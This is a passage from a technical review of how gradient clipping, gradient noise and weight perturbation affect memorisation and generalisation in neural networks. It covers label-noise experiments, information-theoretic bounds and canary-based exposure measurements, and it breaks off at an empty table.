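A stronger test would change the information and hold everything else fixed. Haghifam and colleagues describe a procedure that does this by hiding a copy of its training data in a part of the model that does not affect predictions. The information jumps, but the gap does not change. In the list-of-positions problem, clipping halves the gap without changing the information. The theorems guarantee a small gap when there is little information, but not the converse, so a gap that shrinks under clipping is not evidence that the weights contain less information about the training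 set.

These comparisons also didn't vary the clipping threshold or the strength of added noise. Wang and Mao compared the bound with the gap across network widths and levels of label noise, and Peng and colleagues did so across seven other settings. Wang and Mao did try their clipping rule on noisy labels, but they judged it by training and test accuracy, without checking whether the bound predicted the improvement.

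## Experiments with wrong labels

Wang and Mao tested their clipping rule on data with deliberately wrong labels, and several other groups have run the same kind of experiment. Researchers randomly replace a known fraction of the training labels in a well-labelled dataset, train a network and test it on new images. A random label has no connection with its image or with any other example, so a network can fit it only by memorising that example. With ordinary data, it is harder to tell whether a network that correctly classifies an odd-looking training image has memorised it or learned something that helps with other odd images.

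Random labels also make memorisation easy to measure. If a fifth of the training labels are wrong, a network that has learned the true pattern and memorised nothing has a training accuracy of 80%. A higher accuracy means that the network has memorised some of the wrong labels.

Real labelling errors are rarely random, however. People confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks, and a network can learn this confusion as a general pattern without memorising individual examples.

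### Correct labels come first

Networks tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, explains this by how gradients add up. The sum of 100 gradients of length 1 has length 100 if they all point the same way, but length 10 if they are at right angles to one another. Training therefore moves the weights fastest in directions that help many examples at once. Such directions are also stable, because removing one example hardly changes them, whereas a direction that helps only one example disappears when that example is removed.

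Chatterjee trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST after shuffling the labels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. After 100,000 steps of SGD the network had fitted every training label in all five cases, but it learned the images with intact labels faster than those with wrong ones. With 25% or 50% of the labels shuffled, the images with intact labels accounted for most of the fall in training loss at first, and the wrongly labelled images did later. With 75% shuffled, the wrongly labelled images accounted for most of the fall from the start because there were so many of them. In the 25% and 50% cases, the network goes through a period when it has learned the pattern but few of the errors, which is why early stopping (ending training before the loss reaches its minimum) works well on such data.

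Chatterjee also proposed suppressing the directions that few examples support. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a way to do this called winsorized gradient descent. For each weight separately, it pulls in the most extreme per-example gradients before averaging. Suppose the rule replaces the highest and lowest value for each weight with the next one in. In the four-example minibatch with three gradients of (1, 0) and an outlier of (0, 20), the values for the first weight then change from 1, 1, 1, 0 to 1, 1, 1, 1, and those for the second from 0, 0, 0, 20 to 0, 0, 0, 0. The average is (1, 0), so the outlier has no influence, whereas per-example clipping at C = 1 gave (0.75, 0.25).

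This kind of trimming improved generalisation, and the 2022 paper presents the improvement as direct evidence that weakly supported directions cause memorisation. Like per-example clipping, trimming does not distinguish a rare but correctly labelled photograph from a mislabelled one, so it would remove the influence of both.

### Clipping when gradients start to grow

Wang and Mao saw the gradient dispersion rise when memorisation began, and they designed a rule that reacts to growing gradients. If the norm of the current minibatch gradient is larger than the norm K steps earlier, the rule changes the gradient to

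gₜ → α · ‖gₜ₋ₖ‖ · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖

where α is a fixed fraction, 0.1 in their experiments. If the norm was 0.5 and is now 0.6, the rule shortens the gradient to 0.05. A rise of a fifth thus leads to a cut by a factor of twelve.

Their pseudocode differs slightly. It compares each gradient's norm with the smallest norm since clipping began and scales any longer gradient down to a tenth of that minimum. Minibatch gradients fluctuate, so new minimums soon become rare and the rule shortens the gradient at almost every step. Clipping begins either at a chosen step or when the average norm over one pass through the data exceeds the average over the previous pass.

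Wang and Mao randomised 20% of the MNIST labels in both the training and test sets. With clipping, the network kept a test accuracy of about 80%. Even a perfect classifier would score only 82%, because it would match the 80% of test labels left unchanged and, by chance, a tenth of the random ones. Without clipping, the same network went on to memorise the wrong labels. Clipping delayed the memorisation without slowing the early rise in test accuracy, both on MNIST and with AlexNet on CIFAR-10.

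The clipping rule did not significantly improve results on clean data. Wang and Mao suspect that memorising wrong labels harms predictions on new data, but memorising correct ones does not. AlexNet's test accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 labels did not fall while dispersion rose, so there was little loss of accuracy for clipping to prevent.

Wang and Mao compared the clipping rule only with the same training without clipping. The rule shortens the whole minibatch gradient, so it cannot reduce a wrong label's share of the step. It acts like a sharp cut in the learning rate at about the time memorisation begins. Stopping training then, or lowering the learning rate by a similar factor, might have worked as well, but Wang and Mao did not test either of these or a fixed clipping threshold.

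### Information about the labels

The information explanation makes a more specific prediction about wrong labels. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, split I(S;W) into the information that the weights contain about the training images x and the information I(W;y|x) that they contain about the labels y beyond what the images reveal. They proved that

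expected number of training errors ≥ ( H(y|x) − I(W;y|x) − Σᵢ H(eᵢ) ) / ln(k − 1)

Here H(y|x) is the uncertainty about the labels given the images, k is the number of categories, and H(eᵢ) is the uncertainty about whether the network gets example i wrong.

Suppose 80% of MNIST's labels are replaced with wrong digits chosen uniformly at random. The uncertainty is then 2.26 nats per label. If the weights contain no label information, the training error must be at least 80%. With 0.69 nats (one bit) per example, it must still be at least 40.5%. Fitting all 48,000 training labels takes about 108,000 nats. If label information grows in proportion to the training set, Xu and Raginsky's bound on the generalization gap does not shrink as examples are added. With R = 0.5, the information needed to fit these labels would alone put the bound at 1.06 for any number of examples.

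An experiment that measures only accuracy cannot show that clipping has removed information, because clipping could change the results without removing any, as in the list-of-positions problem.

Harutyunyan and colleagues used the theory to design a training method called LIMIT, which tries to keep label information out of the weights.

1. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the network's raw scores for the categories is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label. The rest of the gradient calculation doesn't use the label, so all label information enters through this vector.
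2. A separate network, the gradient predictor, estimates this vector from the image alone.
3. The classifier trains on the estimated vector and never on the real one.
4. The gradient predictor itself learns from the real vectors, so it could memorise labels and pass them on. A penalty on the length of its estimates discourages this.

The penalty and added noise serve the same purposes as clipping and gradient noise, respectively. When both are used, Pensia and colleagues' formula for a noisy step gives an upper bound on how much label information each step can carry.

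The table gives test accuracy on MNIST with all 48,000 training images, averaged over five splits of the data. Mean absolute error is a loss proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the given label. Laplace noise produces extreme values more often than Gaussian noise.

| Training method | Correct labels | 50% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.2% | 97.2% | 87.2% |
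| Cross-entropy with Gaussian noise | 97.1% | 97.4% | 85.3% |
| Cross-entropy with Laplace noise | 96.7% | 97.6% | 74.5% |
| Mean absolute error | 99.1% | 98.1% | 93.2% |
| LIMIT, Laplace version without noise | 99.3% | 99.0% | 97.7% |

Plain noise lowered accuracy by at least two points on correct labels and raised it by at most 0.4 points when half the labels were wrong. With 80% wrong labels, average accuracy fell, but the results varied so much between splits (by 8 points for Gaussian and 19 for Laplace noise) that the size of the drop is uncertain. This is a narrow test of gradient noise because Harutyunyan and colleagues added noise only to the gradient of the raw scores, not to the gradients of all the weights.

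LIMIT didn't need its own noise either. The versions without it were about as accurate and trained faster. The penalty on length, in contrast, was essential for preventing memorisation. The method works, but Pensia's formula gives no finite bound without noise, so the information bound that motivated LIMIT doesn't cover its best version.

The gains were smaller on harder or more realistic data. When the gradient predictor started from a network trained on cross-entropy, the Gaussian version of LIMIT raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.0% to 90.3% with 40% of the labels wrong, and from 38.8% to 44.1% with 80% wrong. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs in which roughly 40% of the labels are naturally wrong, it raised accuracy from 68.9% to 71.4%.

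### Clipping as a change of loss

In *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues at Google (2020) reached a less favourable conclusion about clipping. They studied a linear classifier with two categories, trained on one example per step. In this setting, clipping the gradient is the same as training without clipping on a different loss. The new loss matches the old one until its slope reaches a threshold, then continues as a straight line. Statisticians call this a Huberised loss, after Peter Huber, who used the idea in 1964 to make averages less sensitive to outliers.

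The Huberised loss keeps rising in a straight line, so the loss on an example with a wrong label can still grow without limit. Menon and colleagues proved that for any threshold there is a dataset that a straight line separates perfectly, but on which the classifier that minimises the Huberised loss does no better than guessing once the labels contain random errors.

Their experiment uses a dataset of this kind from Long and Servedio. Points with a positive first coordinate belong to one category, and their mirror images to the other. A quarter of the data lies near ±(1, 0), a quarter near ±(γ, 5γ) and half near ±(γ, −γ), with γ = 1/24. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate makes almost no mistakes.

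If 20% of the labels are flipped, the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two categories, is lowest when each point gets a score of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favour of its true category. Higher scores raise the loss on the flipped labels more than they lower it on the others. The long points near (1, 0) therefore limit the first weight, while the points near (γ, 5γ) increase the second. Ignoring the small spread around each centre, the best weights are about (1.6, 3.1). The points near (γ, −γ), which are half the data, get a score of (1.6 − 3.1)/24. This is negative, so the classifier gets them wrong.

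Huberising the loss does not fix this. Clipping the gradient differs slightly from Huberising here, because the two are equivalent only if all inputs have the same length. Clipping at a threshold of 0.27 affects only the long points and moves the best weights to about (3.5, 2.9), which puts the centre of the troublesome group just on the correct side. When γ is ten times smaller, clipping fails too.

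Menon and colleagues then proposed clipping only part of the loss. Cross-entropy first turns the network's scores into a probability p for the given label and then takes −ln p. The slope of −ln p is −1/p, which becomes very steep when p is small. Their variant caps the size of this slope at a threshold τ and doesn't change how scores are converted to probabilities. For p below 1/τ the loss becomes 1 + ln τ − τp, which never exceeds 1 + ln τ, or 1.69 for τ = 2. They call this a partially Huberised loss and proved that random label errors can do only limited damage to the solution that minimizes it.

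The table shows how strongly one example pushes up the score of its given label under each loss.

| Probability p of the given label | Cross-entropy | Huberised, slope at most 0.27 | Partially Huberised, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

Ordinary clipping allows every implausible label the same maximum influence on training, while under partial clipping a label has almost no influence once the network assigns it a very low probability.

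Menon and colleagues note that the theorem about guessing concerns linear models and a worst-case dataset, and that deep networks are unlikely to fail so badly. The equivalence with a changed loss also holds for per-example clipping of larger minibatches, since each clipped gradient is still the gradient of the modified loss. It doesn't hold for minibatch clipping, where the amount of shortening depends on all the examples in the minibatch.

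### Deep networks and a replication

Menon and colleagues also trained deep networks with minibatch clipping at a threshold of 0.1. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, repeated the experiments with their own code and found that the original paper had misreported some settings. For example, the published threshold of 1.0 for the Huberised loss would have left the logistic loss unchanged, because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1. With corrected settings and 20% of labels flipped, they reproduced the failure on the Long and Servedio data almost exactly. Models trained with the partially Huberised loss classified the data perfectly, while those trained with the logistic and Huberised losses did no better than chance.

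The results for deep networks differed more. This table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network.

| Wrong labels | Plain, Menon | Clipped, Menon | Plain, Mizrahi | Clipped, Mizrahi | Partially Huberised, Mizrahi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.4% | 88.3% | 95.8% | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| 20% | 72.4% | 68.7% | 84.0% | 82.6% | 92.8% |
| 40% | 61.4% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 78.7% | 87.8% |
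| 60% | 40.6% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 67.6% | 73.2% |

In the original experiments, clipping helped only at the highest noise level, where it added 3.6 points of accuracy. In the replication, it added 24 points at that level and 11 points at 40% noise. In both sets of experiments, clipping this hard lowered accuracy when the labels were correct, and clipping lowered accuracy greatly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. On that dataset, Mizrahi and colleagues measured 23.5% accuracy with clipping and 75.4% without it when the labels were correct, and 12.9% with clipping and 26.7% without it when 60% of the labels were wrong.

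Partial clipping also needs tuning. On CIFAR-100, a network initially gives each label a probability of about 0.01. At τ = 10, an example's gradient is then only a tenth of its usual size, so correct labels are hard to learn too. In the replication, this setting scored below plain cross-entropy at every noise level, and with no wrong labels it scored 60.6% against 75.4%. At τ = 50, the initial gradient is about half its usual size. This setting matched cross-entropy with no wrong labels and beat it by 3.7 points with 20% wrong labels, but by only 0.2 points with 60%.

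### A threshold that changes during training

A tight threshold slows learning at the start, when the model gives every label a low probability p, and is most useful later, when wrong labels have a lower p than correct ones. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, therefore reset the threshold for the slope 1/p at every step.

The method fits two Gaussian curves to the cross-entropy losses of recent examples. It treats the curve with the lower mean as the correctly labelled examples and the other as the wrongly labelled ones. From the two curves, it estimates the ratio of the average clipped gradient on wrongly labelled examples to that on correctly labelled ones. It then searches for the clipping threshold that brings this ratio down to a preset value.

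Suppose that the correct labels have p = 0.9 and the wrong ones p = 0.01. Their slopes are 1.1 and 100, a ratio of 90. A threshold of 10 lowers the ratio to 9, and a threshold of 2 lowers it to 1.8. Even lower thresholds would shrink the ratio more, but they would also clip more of the correct labels, so the method does not go below the preset value.

Ye and colleagues tested several kinds of label error on CIFAR-10. Asymmetric errors replace the correct category with particular other categories, and image-dependent errors are more likely on some images than on others.

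| Kind of error | Cross-entropy | Partial clipping, fixed threshold | Partial clipping, changing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% | 51.6% | 84.6% | 85.2% |
| Asymmetric | 76.2% | 59.0% | 81.5% |
| Image-dependent | 60.4% | 44.2% | 78.3% |
| Real-world | 64.4% | 79.8% | 81.5% |

The changing threshold made little difference for random errors at this level. It mattered most for asymmetric and image-dependent errors, on which a fixed threshold did worse than no clipping.

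Lowering the threshold linearly over time achieved more than half of the optimised threshold's gain over a fixed one, without estimating which labels were wrong. Averaged over five kinds and levels of label error, the fixed threshold reached 60.4%, the linearly falling one 68.4%, and the optimised one 74.0%.

Ye and colleagues also proved limits on the harm from wrong labels, but these are loose at practical thresholds. With ten categories, 50% random errors and τ = 2, training on the noisy labels can raise the loss on correct labels by at most 1.56 above its minimum, but the loss can't exceed 1.69 anyway. The limit falls to zero as τ approaches 1, but the loss then approaches the mean absolute error, which is hard to train on.

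### Which gradient, when and how hard

The different results make more sense given how each method changes the wrong labels' share of the step. Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong and that, late in training, the network gives the correct labels a probability of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.01. If we take the pushes from the table of losses and ignore their directions, the wrong labels supply 71% of the total push under plain cross-entropy. Minibatch clipping leaves this share at 71%, capping each example's slope at 0.27 lowers it to 40%, and partial clipping at τ = 2 lowers it to 5%.

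Minibatch clipping can therefore reduce memorisation only by changing how far and when the weights move. In the replication, a threshold of 0.1 and an initial learning rate of 0.1 limited each gradient step to a length of 0.01. The CIFAR-10 networks took about 312,000 steps and the CIFAR-100 networks about 78,000. The shorter training may be why clipping did so much damage on CIFAR-100, where the networks probably had not finished learning the correct labels.

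If clipping mainly limits how far training gets, early stopping should give similar results. None of these studies compared the two directly, but a rough comparison across papers is possible. Harutyunyan and colleagues ended training when accuracy on held-out images with equally noisy labels stopped improving, and they chose each method's final model by that accuracy, which amounts to early stopping. Their plain cross-entropy networks reached 81.0% on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels and 69.0% with 60%. Mizrahi and colleagues trained for a fixed 400 passes through the data. With 40% wrong labels, they got 67.8% without clipping and 78.7% with it, and with 60% they got 44.0% and 67.6%.

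Early stopping thus appears to match minibatch clipping on this kind of data, but the two groups used different networks and optimisers, so the comparison is only suggestive. The methods that treat examples differently from one another did better than both. At 60% wrong labels, partial clipping reached 73.2% in the replication, and LIMIT reached 81.9% in its original paper.

These gains depend on the errors having little in common. When a whole category is mislabelled in the same way, the gradients of the wrong labels reinforce one another, and the network learns them much as it would learn a true pattern. On CIFAR-100 with asymmetric errors, Ye and colleagues measured 45.4% accuracy with their changing threshold and 45.3% with plain cross-entropy. On a subset of WebVision, a collection of web images with naturally noisy labels, the changing threshold raised accuracy from 68.5% to 70.3%.

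## Experiments that add noise on clean benchmarks

Most standard benchmarks contain few wrong labels, and Wang and Mao's clipping rule brought no significant gain on such data. Added noise has done better on these benchmarks, but researchers have judged it almost entirely by test accuracy, which can rise because the network overfits less or because it trains better.

### Noise that fades during training

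Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, tried gradient noise on several kinds of network that were hard to train at the time. They added Gaussian noise to every component of the gradient at step t, with variance

σₜ² = c / (1 + t)^0.55

where c was 0.01, 0.3 or 1. With c = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1 at the first step, 0.015 after 1,000 steps and 0.004 after 100,000. The form of the schedule comes from Welling and Teh, and noise that faded worked better than noise of constant strength.

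The first test used a network with 20 hidden layers of 50 units each, trained on MNIST. Each setting had 40 runs. Half of them used a learning rate so small that training was usually very slow, which explains the low averages in the table. All figures are test accuracies.

| Starting weights | Clipping threshold | Best run, no noise | Best run, noise | Average, no noise | Average, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
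| Simple random | None | 89.9% | 96.7% | 43.1% | 52.7% |
| Simple random | 10 | 95.7% | 97.0% | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Carefully scaled random | 10 | 97.4% | 97.2% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| All zero | 10 | 11.4% | 94.5% | 10.1% | 49.7% |

If all the weights start at zero, the hidden units output zero and the gradients between layers vanish, so plain training cannot start. Noise pushes the weights away from zero, so learning can begin. Noise made no difference when the starting weights were well chosen, and it did not help a network with only five layers. In these experiments, noise fixed an optimisation problem, and tuning the clipping threshold also fixed much of it.

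Neelakantan and colleagues reported both training and validation error for only one kind of model, a memory network that answers questions about short texts. When they trained it in a single stage, noise lowered the training error from 10.5% to 9.6% and the validation error from 19.5% to 16.6%. Of the 2.9-point drop in validation error, 0.9 came from a better fit to the training data and 2.0 from a smaller gap between training and validation error. When they first trained a simpler version of the network and continued from its weights, noise lowered the training error from 6.2% to 5.9% and the validation error from 10.9% to 10.8%, so the gap grew slightly. Results varied between runs, and the paper gives typical figures without a measure of spread, so the second comparison is close to a tie.

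Noise also made networks that learn small algorithms succeed more often. One was trained to multiply 20-digit binary numbers and tested on 200-digit ones. Out of 7,290 runs, 28 had an error below 1% without noise and 58 with it. It is unclear from these counts whether the failed runs fitted their training data badly or fitted it but failed on longer numbers.

The noise was too weak for Pensia's bound to be informative about these results. With c = 0.01 and gradients clipped at 10, the formula allows 5,000 nats of information in the first step alone. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, the limit on the gap between training and test error rates exceeds 1, the largest possible gap, after about ten steps.

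*On the energy landscape of deep networks* (2015) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with gradient noise that shrank during training, and test error fell slightly, from 8.42% to 8.16%. A shrinking push in one fixed direction lowered it further, to 7.95%. Pensia's proof requires fresh noise at every step, so it doesn't cover the fixed-direction method.

### Averaging the loss over nearby weights

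Gaussian model perturbation (GMP), Wang and Mao's form of weight perturbation, minimises

L(w) + ρ · E[ L(w + δ) − L(w) ]

where L is the training loss, δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight, and ρ sets how much the noisy copies count. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so each step draws k noise vectors and uses

(1 − ρ) · L(w) + (ρ/k) · Σᵢ L(w + δᵢ)

on the current minibatch. This takes k + 1 forward passes through the network instead of one. With k = 3, training took about 1.76 times as long as usual. Wang and Mao used ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.03.

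A second-order expansion shows why this penalises curvature.

1. For small δ, L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ, where g is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives.
2. Each δᵢ is zero on average, so the middle term disappears when we average over the noise.
3. The noise in different weights is independent, so δᵢδⱼ averages to zero unless i = j, when it averages to σ².
4. Only the diagonal of H remains, and the average loss is L(w) + (σ²/2) · Tr(H).

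GMP therefore approximately minimises L(w) + (ρσ²/2) · Tr(H).

The penalty can affect training only where the curvature varies. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the noise raises the loss by a constant and doesn't move the minimum. The expansion also holds only for small noise, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 in each of a million weights moves the weight vector a distance of about 30.

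The table gives test accuracy for two deep convolutional networks, averaged over ten runs. MixUp trains on blends of pairs of images. Adversarial model perturbation (AMP) is closely related to GMP, but minimises the highest loss among nearby weights instead of the average loss.

| Method | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet18, CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
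| Plain training | 93.68% | 72.16% | 94.98% | 75.69% |
| MixUp | 94.52% | 73.19% | 95.91% | 78.22% |
| AMP | 94.35% | 74.40% | 96.03% | 78.49% |
| GMP, k = 3 | 94.33% | 74.45% | 95.64% | 78.05% |
| GMP, k = 10 | 94.45% | 75.09% | 95.71% | 78.07% |

GMP's largest gain over plain training was 2.9 points, for VGG16 on CIFAR-100, which is about ten times the standard deviation between runs. It also beat AMP there by 0.7 points. On CIFAR-10, GMP gained 0.8 points over plain training and scored just below MixUp. With the second network, AMP and MixUp both beat GMP on both datasets. More noisy copies did not always help. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, VGG16 scored 97.18% with three copies and 97.09% with ten.

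Wang and Mao ran only GMP themselves. They copied the results for the other methods, apparently including plain training, from the paper that introduced AMP, so differences in code could account for part of any gap between GMP and the other methods.

Wang and Mao also reported only test accuracy for GMP. Networks like these usually fit the CIFAR training images almost perfectly, so higher test accuracy means a smaller gap between training and test error. But it doesn't necessarily mean that the weights contain less information about the training data. Wang and Mao designed GMP to lower the bound's flatness term, not its trajectory term, so its success supports the part of the bound that concerns curvature.

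### Noise that cancels itself

Independent noise added to the step piles up in the weights. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, compared it with noise that each step partly takes back:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ + ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ

Consecutive noise terms tend to point in opposite directions, which is why the noise is called anticorrelated. Suppose each gradient step removes 1% of the distance to the minimum in some direction. The variance in that direction then builds up to about 50σ² with independent noise and about σ² with anticorrelated noise.

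This scheme is weight perturbation in disguise. Let zₜ = wₜ − ξₜ be the weights without their latest dose of noise. Subtracting ξₜ₊₁ from both sides of the update gives

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η · (gradient at zₜ + ξₜ)

So z follows gradient descent with each gradient computed at randomly perturbed weights, which is GMP with ρ = 1 and one noisy copy. By the same expansion, its average step descends L + (σ²/2) · Tr(H).

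Orvieto and colleagues compared gradient descent with and without noise on a loss they call the widening valley, ½v²‖u‖², where v is one weight and u is a vector of d weights. Every point with v = 0 has zero loss and total curvature ‖u‖², so the valley gets flatter as u approaches 0. Without noise, gradient descent stops wherever it first reaches v = 0. Noise that moves v away from zero creates a gradient that shrinks u.

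A rough calculation for small steps shows that, with independent noise, this pull lowers ‖u‖² by about σ² per step, but the noise in the d components of u raises it by dσ². If d is 100, the weights drift towards the sharp end. Anticorrelated noise hardly accumulates in u, so the pull reduces ‖u‖² by a fraction of about 2ησ² at each step until little is left. Orvieto and colleagues proved a formal version of this result, in which the weights leave the region on its sharp side under independent noise in high dimensions and on its flat side under anticorrelated noise.

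They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 7,500 images, large enough to remove most of SGD's own randomness. Anticorrelated noise found flatter minima and reached higher test accuracy than independent noise did at any strength. In another experiment, they let training settle in a poor minimum for 75 passes through the data before adding noise. Anticorrelated noise then brought the accuracy close to that of ordinary SGD with minibatches of 128. Adding it to ordinary SGD helped more at a batch size of 1,024 than at 128, perhaps because SGD's own fluctuations outweigh it when minibatches are small.

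The information explanation does not easily account for the better test accuracy of the noise that leaves only its latest addition in the weights. At equal strength, independent noise should hide more about the training data because it accumulates, and it is the kind that Pensia's proof covers. Chen, Mo and Yang (2025) also prove, in *The Generalization Error Bound for a Stochastic Gradient Descent Family*, that independent noise shrinks the main term of a generalisation bound, though they warn that it can disturb convergence.

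The evidence is indirect because Orvieto and colleagues did not measure information. In the main ResNet-18 experiment, they also switched the noise off after 250 passes so that the network could converge, and Pensia's bound is infinite for any run that ends with noiseless steps. They add that flatness may correlate with test accuracy without causing it.

### How many noisy passes

A single noisy gradient is a poor estimate of the average over many noise draws. At weights w + δ the gradient is roughly g + Hδ, plus a smaller term that pushes towards lower curvature. Hδ averages to zero over many draws, but in one draw it can be much larger than the curvature-lowering term.

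*Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) reports that simply adding noise to the weights before computing the gradient does not work well in practice. It instead averages the gradients at two noisy points, w + δ and w − δ, so that Hδ cancels exactly. This two-point method regularised the curvature and improved generalisation in pretraining, fine-tuning and instruction tuning. The paper's theorem, which bounds the loss using the trace of H, applies to both methods, so using it to distinguish them requires measuring the curvature each produces.

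In *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues (2026) give every example in the minibatch its own weight noise. Adding this noise to the weights directly would require a separate copy of them for each example. But when a layer multiplies an input x by a weight matrix, Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in the matrix adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ‖x‖ to each output, so the noise can be added to the outputs instead. For x = (3, 4) and σ = 0.02, each output gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging over the minibatch then also averages the Hδ terms, which probably explains why one noisy pass is enough.

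They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100, with five random starts per setting and noise strengths from 0.00125 to 0.08.

| Noise | Test error at the best strength |
|---|---|
| None | 69.9% |
| One draw shared by the whole minibatch | 65.1% |
| One draw per example, equal in all weights | 62.4% |
| One draw per example, scaled by past gradients | 62.1% |

Using more draws per example did not reduce the error, which was 61.9% with one draw and 62.6% with 128. The one-draw figure differs by about half a point from the table's figure for what appears to be the same method, so the scaled noise's 0.3-point advantage is too small to matter. Shared noise at the highest strength, 0.08, raised the error to 72.1%, above that of the network without noise.

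Simple noise recovers most of the benefit in this setting, but the network misclassifies more than 60% of the test images, compared with about 28% for plainly trained VGG16. Leblanc and colleagues did not report the weaker network's training error, so the gain could come from easier optimisation. On two text classification tasks, the best noise lowered the error by only 0.11 points.

### Common and rare classes

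Clean benchmarks usually have the same number of examples in every class, so they don't show one difference between clipping and noise. Li (2026) points out in *Gradient Perturbation* that when some classes have many more examples than others, the common classes typically produce larger gradients, so clipping mainly slows learning on those. Gaussian noise has the same expected size for every class, so it disturbs the gradients of rare classes more, relative to their size. If a common class contributes a gradient of length 10 and a rare class one of length 0.1, noise of length 0.1 is 1% of the first and as large as the second.

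Whether clipping spares rare classes depends on where training applies it. Minibatch clipping shortens every example's contribution by the same factor. Per-example clipping acts on examples that the network predicts badly, which probably come more often from the rare classes, so it could slow learning on the classes that need more of it.

Li proposes lengthening gradients for rare classes and shortening them for common ones. On a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest, this method reached 32.0% accuracy, 6.1 points higher than sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which, like AMP, trains on the worst nearby weights.

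Li compared the methods on the ordinary, balanced CIFAR datasets, using two deep networks. Gradient noise lowered test error in all four cases, by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. SAM lowered it by 0.4 to 1.6 points and the class-by-class method by 0.7 to 2.3. The comparison did not include clipping.

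## Experiments with planted examples, and clipping in large speech models

Test accuracy cannot show whether the weights contain less information about particular training examples. Privacy researchers test this more directly by planting invented examples, called canaries, in the training data and checking whether the trained model has memorised them. Each canary contains a random secret, which a model can learn only by memorising it, as with a random label. A few canaries among thousands of ordinary examples also barely change the rest of training, whereas wrong labels on a fifth of the data change it a lot.

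### The exposure score

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, developed the method for language models. In one test, they added a sentence with a made-up social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a network with about 600,000 weights on the result. When they typed the sentence and the first few digits, the network supplied the rest. They measure this kind of memorisation with a score called exposure:

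exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

R is the set of all secrets that the researchers could have planted. The rank is the planted secret's position when the model orders all of R from most to least likely. If the secret is a nine-digit number, |R| is 10⁹, so a secret ranked first has an exposure of 29.9, one ranked 1,000th has 19.9, and one halfway down the list has 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying the secrets in the model's order.

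If a model has learned nothing about a canary, the canary's rank is random, and its exposure has a median of 1 and a mean of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. Scores near these values therefore give no evidence of memorisation. The highest possible score depends on the size of R, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare.

Exposure is related to I(W;Zᵢ), the information that the weights contain about one example. If the planted nine-digit number always ranks first among all possible numbers, the weights contain all the information about it, which is ln 10⁹ = 20.7 nats. Low exposure doesn't prove that the weights contain little information about the number, because they could contain it in a form that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

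### Exposure and overfitting can move separately

Carlini and colleagues trained the same small network on 5% of the news text so that it would overfit quickly. Test loss was lowest after ten passes through the data and then rose. Exposure peaked at the same point and was slightly lower by the fortieth pass, although the network had overfitted much more by then. Weight decay reduced the overfitting but had no effect on exposure. Dropout did not significantly reduce exposure either.

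This is less surprising given how little one canary contributes to the generalisation gap. If memorising a canary lowers its loss by 20.7 nats in a training set of 50,000 examples, the gap grows by only 0.0004 nats. Canaries show how a training method handles the most unusual examples, but most of the gap comes from ordinary ones.

Carlini and colleagues clipped each example's gradient to a maximum length of 10 and added a tiny amount of noise. The canary's exposure fell from 31.0 to 2.8, while the test loss rose from 1.17 to 1.26. Clipping probably caused most of the change because there was so little noise, but they did not report a run with clipping alone.

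### Speech at four times the normal speed

Canaries are harder to design for speech recognition. A good recogniser can transcribe a clip of random words it has never heard, so an accurate transcript doesn't prove memorisation. This is why exposure was low when Wang and colleagues planted such clips in their 2023 study. They then had a speech synthesiser read the words at four times normal speed. Models that had not trained on these fast clips got almost every character wrong, so only memorisation could explain an accurate transcript.

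Each canary consists of seven words drawn at random from the 10,000 most common words in LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded readings. The researchers made 20 canaries for each number of insertions from 1 to 16. They ranked each one by its character error rate against 20,000 fast clips that the model had not trained on, which makes the highest possible exposure 14.3. The larger of their two models was a Conformer, a common type of speech network, with 600 million weights. They trained it on unlabelled speech for a million steps, then on LibriSpeech and the canaries for 20,000 steps. Each step used 128 processors, with four clips on each.

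The table gives the average exposures from the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues. The adaptive version bases its threshold on the length of the shortest group gradient.

| Times inserted | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
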